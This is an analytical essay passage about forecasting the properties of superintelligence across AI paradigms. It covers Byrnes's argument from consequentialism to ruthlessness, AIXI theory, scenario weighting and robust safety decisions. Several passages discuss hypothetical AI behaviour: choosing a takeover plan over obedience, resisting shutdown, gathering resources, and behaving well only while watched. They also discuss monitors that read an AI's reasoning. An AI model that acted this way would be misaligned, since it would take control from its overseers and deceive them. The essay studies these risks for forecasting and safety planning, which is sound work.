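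People seem to be a counterexample to the step from consequentialism to ruthlessness. In Byrnes's own account, humanity got from the Stone Age to a modern economy through consequentialism, and most people aren't ruthless. He answers that people have innate social drives, which an AI would lack by default. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim depend on the system's design, because consequentialism then leads to ruthlessness only if nothing else in the system restrains it.

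He concedes in *Foom & Doom 2* that he strongly expects a superintelligence to have some preferences about the future, because an AI has to want ambitious things to happen in order to bring them about. But he thinks it could also have other preferences, including ones about what happens along the way. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* he sketches an AI that rates each plan on whether it will lead to many paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control throughout, then picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI that wanted humans to be in control in the end could take over now and hand power back in a thousand years.

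Whether such an AI stays obedient depends largely on how it combines the ratings. Suppose it adds the number of paperclips to a bonus of 10,000 for keeping humans in control. An obedient plan that makes 1,000 paperclips scores 11,000, while a takeover that makes a million scores a million, so the AI chooses the takeover despite the bonus. If each rating instead runs from 0 to 1, the obedient plan might get 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and the takeover 1 + 0 = 1, so the AI chooses the obedient plan. Byrnes's wording suggests something like the second version. One commenter complained that the sketch was too abstract, and that Byrnes ought to write "humans remain in control" as mathematics in a toy environment and see whether it holds up. The complaint is fair, because people who have tried to define properties like this precisely have found it very hard.

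Byrnes also considers whether competition might push an AI with mixed preferences to become a pure consequentialist, since purer rivals might outcompete it. He answers that he mostly expects one AI to end up without rivals, and that it wouldn't need to be a pure consequentialist to get there. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't one, but a million sped-up copies of him working together could probably stop anybody from building a competitor. This reply relies on Byrnes's forecast of a fast takeoff. If several superintelligences developed side by side over some years, as Greenblatt's slower takeoff might allow, the worry about competition would be harder to dismiss.

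Another worry is that when the AI reflected on its preferences, those about the future would override its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend will put all their intelligence into being one, rather than treat friendship as a rule with loopholes.

The worry he takes most seriously is that the model that earns the most reward in training may be one that explicitly pursues reward and nothing else, so better training would bring real models closer to that. He calls this worry "real and scary" for brain-like AGI, but only because developers normally use reward functions that respond to outward behaviour. He thinks human compassion comes from a different kind of reward function, which an AI could perhaps have too, and he is trying to find such a function.

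Byrnes's argument therefore supports a weaker but more defensible claim than his title suggests. A superintelligent consequentialist doesn't have to be ruthless, but it probably will be if developers train it in the usual way and nobody invents anything better. This is a forecast about a family of training methods and the state of research on them.

### What universal AI adds

There is one mathematical theory that really does cover every design. Genewein and colleagues use it to mark the upper end of the scale on which they place AGI and superintelligence. Its central measure, the Legg-Hutter score, rates an agent π by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

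Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit description gets about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit description.

AIXI has the highest possible score, so no agent does better on average under these weights, though a specialised program may beat it at a particular task. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, drops or downgrades those that don't fit what it observes, and plans for the highest expected reward given the rest. It explores only when it expects the information to be useful. AIXI's way of predicting also makes the fewest mistakes on average over computable environments. These limits apply to every possible design, including those nobody has thought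 of.

Unfortunately the limits are very far away. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for each small improvement. Genewein and colleagues' theoretical case for current methods rests partly on viewing pretraining on varied data as a crude approximation of AIXI's predictor. They also list hard physical and logical limits on any superintelligence, such as the speed of light, but warn that it isn't easy to tell from these whether a superintelligence could do a specific thing like stop ageing.

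The theory provides almost no information about goals. The reward function is part of the environment, so AIXI pursues whatever reward it is given, and the score adds up its performance over all computable reward functions. In effect, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is built into the formula. A high score means an agent could do well at nearly any goal, so it doesn't help predict which goal the agent will have. The theory also leaves open how heavily the agent should weigh distant rewards against immediate ones, and in the paperclip example that choice determined whether the machine had any reason to resist being switched off.

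AIXI is even worse at dealing with the off switch itself. It can't be computed, so it isn't among the computable environments it considers, and it can't represent itself as a part of the world that somebody might unplug. In its standard form, then, the most general theory of intelligence available has no natural way to represent the situation of Omohundro's chess robot. A recent extension of the theory does let agents reason about worlds that contain other agents like themselves.

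### Generality costs detail

An argument that covers every design can predict only what all those designs have in common, so each extra prediction needs a further assumption. The arguments above form a rough sequence, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows before it.

| Assumption about the AI | What it adds to the forecast |
|---|---|
| It is a physical computing system | Limits on what it can do, and nothing about its goals |
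| It is very good at planning | It could have almost any goal |
| It chooses actions for their effects on the distant future | It often has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources |
| Nothing else it cares about outweighs that reason | It acts on the reason when it expects to succeed |
| Its developers reward only outward behaviour | It may learn to behave well only while people can catch it |

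The first two assumptions are nearly certain to hold for any superintelligence. The third is likely for many designs, but it is more doubtful if superintelligence comes from imitation. The last two depend on what developers do, and a new training method could make either false.

The alarming forecasts are at the bottom of the table, but people often present them with a confidence that only the forecasts at the top justify. Omohundro's chess robot would break into other machines only if it cared about future games and had no other concern that would stop it, yet he offered the prediction for systems of any design. A forecaster can still use his argument by saying which of these assumptions it needs and how likely a given kind of AI is to satisfy them.

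## Combine the scenarios into one forecast

Most people who need a forecast about superintelligence don't know which paradigm will get there. They can still make a conditional forecast for each one, multiply it by the chance that the paradigm gets there first, and add up the results:

P(property) = Σᵢ P(paradigm i gets there first) × P(property | paradigm i gets there first)

The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping. The four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe can't serve as the scenarios, because they can all happen at once. It is easier to sort scenarios by where the first superintelligence gets its competence. The scenarios' weights add up to 1 only if we assume that somebody builds a superintelligence, so a forecast about 2050 also needs a scenario in which nobody has built one by then.

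### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the property is that people can read the AI's reasoning. The numbers below are illustrative, because the few published estimates of the weights are far apart and nobody has measured the conditional forecasts.

| What gets there first | Weight | Chance of readable reasoning | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current recipe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A known alternative | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
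| A design nobody has described yet | 0.2 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.28 to 0.48 |

A researcher who is 90% sure that people could read a superintelligent language model's reasoning would replace the first 0.5 in the third column with 0.9. The total would then be between 0.48 and 0.68, so even a very optimistic view of language models doesn't justify a 90% forecast for superintelligence in general.

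Moving weight from one paradigm to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between their conditional forecasts. If the forecaster moves 0.2 from the current recipe to the known alternatives, the total falls by 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.08, to between 0.20 and 0.40. If both paradigms had the same chance of readable reasoning, the forecaster would not need to settle which is more likely, because moving weight between them would not change the total.

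Going by the weights, further research would help most in the first row. Raising the chance of readable reasoning by 0.1 there adds 0.05 to the total, compared with 0.03 in the second row and 0.02 in the third.

Averages can mislead when the forecast is about a quantity. Suppose there is a 70% chance that superintelligence needs a million chips and a 30% chance that it needs ten. The average is about 700,000, which is wrong in both cases, and a government that planned for it would miss the ten-chip project. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, the range of possible outcomes widens so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use for decisions. Forecasters of computing needs or the length of a takeoff should report each scenario separately, with its probability.

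The formula also covers only the first superintelligence. If that system is a language model and soon builds a quite different kind of AI, a correct forecast about the first system could be out of date within a year.

### How unknown designs limit confidence

Let w be the weight on unknown designs and u the chance that they have the property. Even if the property is certain under every known design, a forecaster who wants an overall confidence of c needs

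(1 − w) + w × u ≥ c, or u ≥ 1 − (1 − c)/w

With w at 0.2, being 95% confident requires u to be at least 0.75.

| Weight on unknown designs | u needed for 95% confidence | u needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.975 |

In practice the known designs aren't certain either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. They wrote the full probability as

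P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens in that case, the real figure is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

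One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments about superintelligence are surely less reliable than biomedical papers. Suppose an argument makes someone 99% sure of a property under the known designs, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case they would say 50%. Their confidence should be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. If they give unknown designs a weight of 0.2, they would have to be almost 99% sure of the property under designs nobody has described to reach 95% overall.

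The limit applies equally to forecasts of safety and of catastrophe. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's estimate of a 1% risk of extinction, which Steven Byrnes discusses in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), is a 99% forecast of survival. For their estimate to hold, if superintelligence is certain to arrive and unknown designs have a weight of 0.2, the risk from those designs can be at most 5%, even if all the others are perfectly safe. If there is only an even chance that anyone builds a superintelligence, the risk from those designs can be at most 10%. Belrose argues that her case covers a very wide range of designs, and the 1% figure depends heavily on her being right.

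On the other side, Lawfare quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's claim that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". *The Problem*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Both statements are conditional, so someone can be very confident in them without giving any weight to unknown designs. But the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits the condition. Someone who is 98% sure of catastrophe under known designs, and wants to be 95% sure overall, must be at least 83% sure of it under unknown ones. They also have to explain why a method that came with a much better understanding of AI wouldn't help.

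A forecaster can exceed these limits with good enough arguments. Any argument might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, and either would be enough to establish the property, the chance that both fail is 9%. But arguments about all possible AIs often share a premise, such as that the AI searches for ways to bring about distant outcomes, so they tend to fail together.

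### Filling in the unknown term

The simplest value for u is 0.5, on the grounds that nobody knows. In the example, this gives a total of 0.38. But u then depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Someone who distinguishes readable, partly readable and unreadable reasoning, and gives each the same probability, gets one third for readable reasoning, despite knowing no more than someone who chose one half.

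Another way is to use arguments meant to hold for any design, as far as their assumptions allow. An AI that can pass information as lists of numbers doesn't need to use human language unless its training or its developers give it a reason to. That is a fairly good argument for a value well below 0.5. If the forecaster chooses 0.1, the total is 0.30.

They could also reason by analogy. If unknown designs resemble the known alternatives, u is again 0.1. If they resemble a weighted mixture of all the known designs, u is 0.28/0.8 = 0.35, which makes the total 0.35 too. Either analogy could mislead, because people have already described the alternatives that are easiest to think of, and whatever has kept people from thinking of the others may also make them different.

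These methods all give totals between 0.30 and 0.38, a much narrower range than 0.28 to 0.48. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the inputs are guesses and the low guesses rest on similar reasoning about language. A careful forecaster would give the range as 0.28 to 0.48, offer a best guess of, say, 0.32, and explain why they chose it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would probably not trust a forecast made this way if it were about human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by induction, deduction or their own judgment. Insurers can use induction because they have records of thousands of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence. Deduction needs a reliable model of the process, which astronomers have for asteroids but nobody has for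 superintelligence. That leaves judgment, which varies widely between people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody can identify the best judges of such risks from their track records. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, under a common scoring rule, that the first is better.

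That problem is worst for rare disasters and much milder for a question like readable reasoning, where no sensible answer is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and don't mind companies or academics making such forecasts. They make a good case against publishing a single number without the reasoning behind it. They are less convincing when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. As one reader replied, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

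### Acting on a wide range

It is natural to object that a forecast of "somewhere between 28% and 48%" is no help to anyone who has to decide something. But whether it helps depends on the decision. Suppose a company plans to rely on reading its AI's reasoning, and could pay C for a second safeguard that would prevent a loss of L if the reasoning turned out to be unreadable. If p is the chance that people can read it, the second safeguard is worth buying when

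(1 − p) × L > C, or p < 1 − C/L

If the possible loss is ten times the cost of the safeguard, the company should buy the safeguard whenever p is below 0.9. Every value in the range is below 0.9, so the company can act without settling the unknown term. If the safeguard costs 60% of the possible loss, the company should buy it only when p is below 0.4, which falls inside the range. The decision then depends on where p lies in the range, and research that would narrow the range may be worth paying for.

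*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection with the case of *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. The essay also considers the worry that a big enough disaster could justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster. It replies that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are very far from tiny.

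That reply addresses the tiny probabilities but not the harm a wrong decision could do. A planner who takes the worst end of every range could find a reason to forbid almost anything. RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that bad regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. The planner should therefore compare the harm from being wrong in each direction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this comparison for a proposed treaty to stop work that brings superintelligence closer. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to extinction, while halting unnecessarily could deprive a country of the economic, scientific and medical benefits of AI and leave it behind any country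 that cheats.

### Assuming current methods on purpose

Some people study only the first row instead of the whole mixture. In 2016 Paul Christiano defended working on what he called prosaic AGI, which people would build without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the probability of this above 10%, and his argument required only a modest probability. He argued that if it happened, people wouldn't learn much about alignment along the way, because the methods would already be familiar. So he thought it made no sense to put off working on alignment until people knew what powerful AI would look like, because they might already know.

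His other reason is about timing. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the likelier it is to use current methods and the more an hour of alignment work matters now. He guessed that the hour is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI comes later. Suppose there is a 40% chance of superintelligence within 15 years, and the current recipe gets there first in 80% of those cases and 30% of the later ones. Its overall weight is

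0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

If the early cases are treated as ten times as important, the current recipe's weighted share rises to (10 × 0.32 + 0.18) / (10 × 0.4 + 0.6), or about 73%. That is a good reason to work on language models, but the weighting doesn't make them any more likely to become superintelligent, so the 73% shouldn't be used as a forecast.

Christiano also argued that ignorance about details matters less than people think. If the most likely possibility has probability p, learning the truth in advance makes the first hour of work at most 1/p times as valuable, or twice as valuable when p is 0.5. He accepted that someone who guessed wrong might achieve far less than if they had known. But his argument is about the first hour, and if Byrnes is roughly right that more than 95% of the field already treats language models as the path to superintelligence, the next hour may be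 better spent on a neglected alternative, even a less likely one.

The meaning of "current methods" can also change quickly. In 2016 Christiano thought that prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because other approaches would need new ideas to exceed human performance. A few years later the leading systems mostly predicted text, and then developers added a lot of reinforcement learning. Much of his worry about rewards that are easy to calculate but miss what people want applies to today's models, but a detailed plan for the systems of 2016 would have needed major changes.

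In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar approach to strategy called nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. In his scenario, an imaginary company called Magma expects to build such an AI within about a year, using human feedback on many kinds of task. Magma can delay by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor overtaking it.

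Karnofsky thought a concrete story like this would give people a useful starting point for asking how the real future might differ. It also covers a case in which people would have very little time to think. They can repeat the exercise every few years to see how their advice changes. He acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about imaginary futures, and that a world that stays normal until a year before transformative AI implies a faster takeoff than he expected. One reader disliked the name because nearcasts lack the record of success that nowcasts have.

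Google DeepMind combines the two ideas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It aims for safety measures that developers could put in place at any time, so the measures must be ready for the methods that already exist. It gives three reasons for doubting that a new paradigm will take over soon: current methods have a long lead in expertise and investment, their success discourages funding for anything else, and no mature alternative shows similar promise. The second reason has weakened since April 2025, because Yann LeCun's and David Silver's companies have each raised more than $1 billion. The paper's detailed analysis extends only to 2030, so even if its reasons hold, they are little help in predicting which methods would produce a superintelligence that arrives in 2040.

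It is fine for these papers to assume current methods, because they all state the assumption. They help fill in one cell of the table, the conditional forecast for the current recipe. A reader would be wrong to treat that cell as the total forecast.

### Decisions that survive a change of paradigm

A planner who can't predict the paradigm can look for decisions that work under several. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, which tests each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the ones in which it fails. Otherwise, according to the paper, people often either deadlock because they can't agree on the assumptions or adopt a confident plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

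Suppose a safety team can spend the year building either a monitor that reads an AI's written reasoning or tests that examine only its behaviour. The monitor would prevent ten serious failures if people can read the AI's reasoning and none if they can't, while the tests would prevent four in either case. If the chance of readable reasoning is between 0.28 and 0.48, the monitor prevents between 2.8 and 4.8 failures on average. That range includes four, so neither choice is clearly better on average, but only the tests are certain to prevent some failures. A team with the resources for both should probably build both, since the monitor can be worth building even if it has only a one-in-three chance of working.

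Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasting AGI. They recommend investments that don't depend on the answer, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what those systems can do, and places for countries to coordinate. These investments strengthen institutions and aren't tied to a particular architecture, so they should keep their value after most paradigm shifts. But expert evaluators are of little help if a small, unknown group goes from an unimpressive program to superintelligence in two weeks.

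| Decision | What it relies on | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Train government evaluators and give them early access | Developers are known and there is time for tests | A sudden takeoff in a small, unknown group |
| Improve monitors that read written reasoning | The AI reasons in text that people understand | Most known alternatives, and language models with much more unwritten reasoning |
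| Restrict very large training runs | Superintelligence needs a large cluster | Brain-like AGI, if Byrnes is right about its computing needs |
| Search for a reward function that produces compassion | The AI's goals come mainly from reward | A language model whose goals come mainly from imitation |

Planners can prepare the more specialised measures in advance and decide what would trigger them. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research, either of which would be a sign of rapid progress. A sign of a new paradigm might be a leading company training its best model without human text, or a small system mastering unfamiliar subjects with far less data than a language model needs. The RAND researchers are wary of automatic triggers, though, because AI has already passed several milestones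 that once seemed remarkable without any single one changing policy dramatically.

They also caution against treating every trend as equally reliable. They rate growth in computing power as a robust signal but the continuation of scaling laws as only a medium one, because it depends on the current paradigm and measures of progress lasting. If a successor to language models does badly on the same tests until shortly before it overtakes them, a planner who watches only language models' scores might have no warning of it.

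### A checklist for someone else's forecast

The same questions apply to a long report and to a single sentence in a newspaper. A forecast that fails one of them may still be right, but its stated confidence needs adjusting. The errors appear roughly in the order a reader would come across them.

| Error | How it shows in the text | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The design is unstated | The forecast is about "AI" or "superintelligence", but every example is a chatbot | Would the author predict the same of an AI that had never seen human text? |
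| "New paradigm" is left vague | The phrase covers both better memory and a machine with no neural network | Where would the system get its abilities? |
| The target changes | Evidence about mathematics or automated AI research supports a claim about superintelligence | Which of the three is the forecast about? |
| A new paradigm counts as a delay | "Language models won't get there, so it is decades away" | What is the separate argument about dates? |
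| Nothing is left for the unknown | The chances of the named designs add up to 100% | How much weight would the author give to a design nobody has described? |
| The condition disappears | "If current methods scale" is in the introduction but not in the conclusion or the title | What happens to the number when the other scenarios come back in? |
| Evidence carries over in one direction | Alarming experiments on language models count, while reassuring ones are "only about chatbots", or the reverse | Do both depend on the same mechanism? |
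| A general argument hides an assumption | "Any sufficiently intelligent system will…" | How must the system choose its actions for this to follow? |
| Confidence exceeds the limit | 95% or more, without a word about unknown designs | How high must the figure for those designs be, and what supports it? |
| An average conceals a split | "Takeoff will take about three years", from one scenario of weeks and another of six years | What are the separate scenarios and their weights? |
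| Nothing could change the forecast | Each new result, good or bad, confirms it | What did the author say in advance would count against it? |
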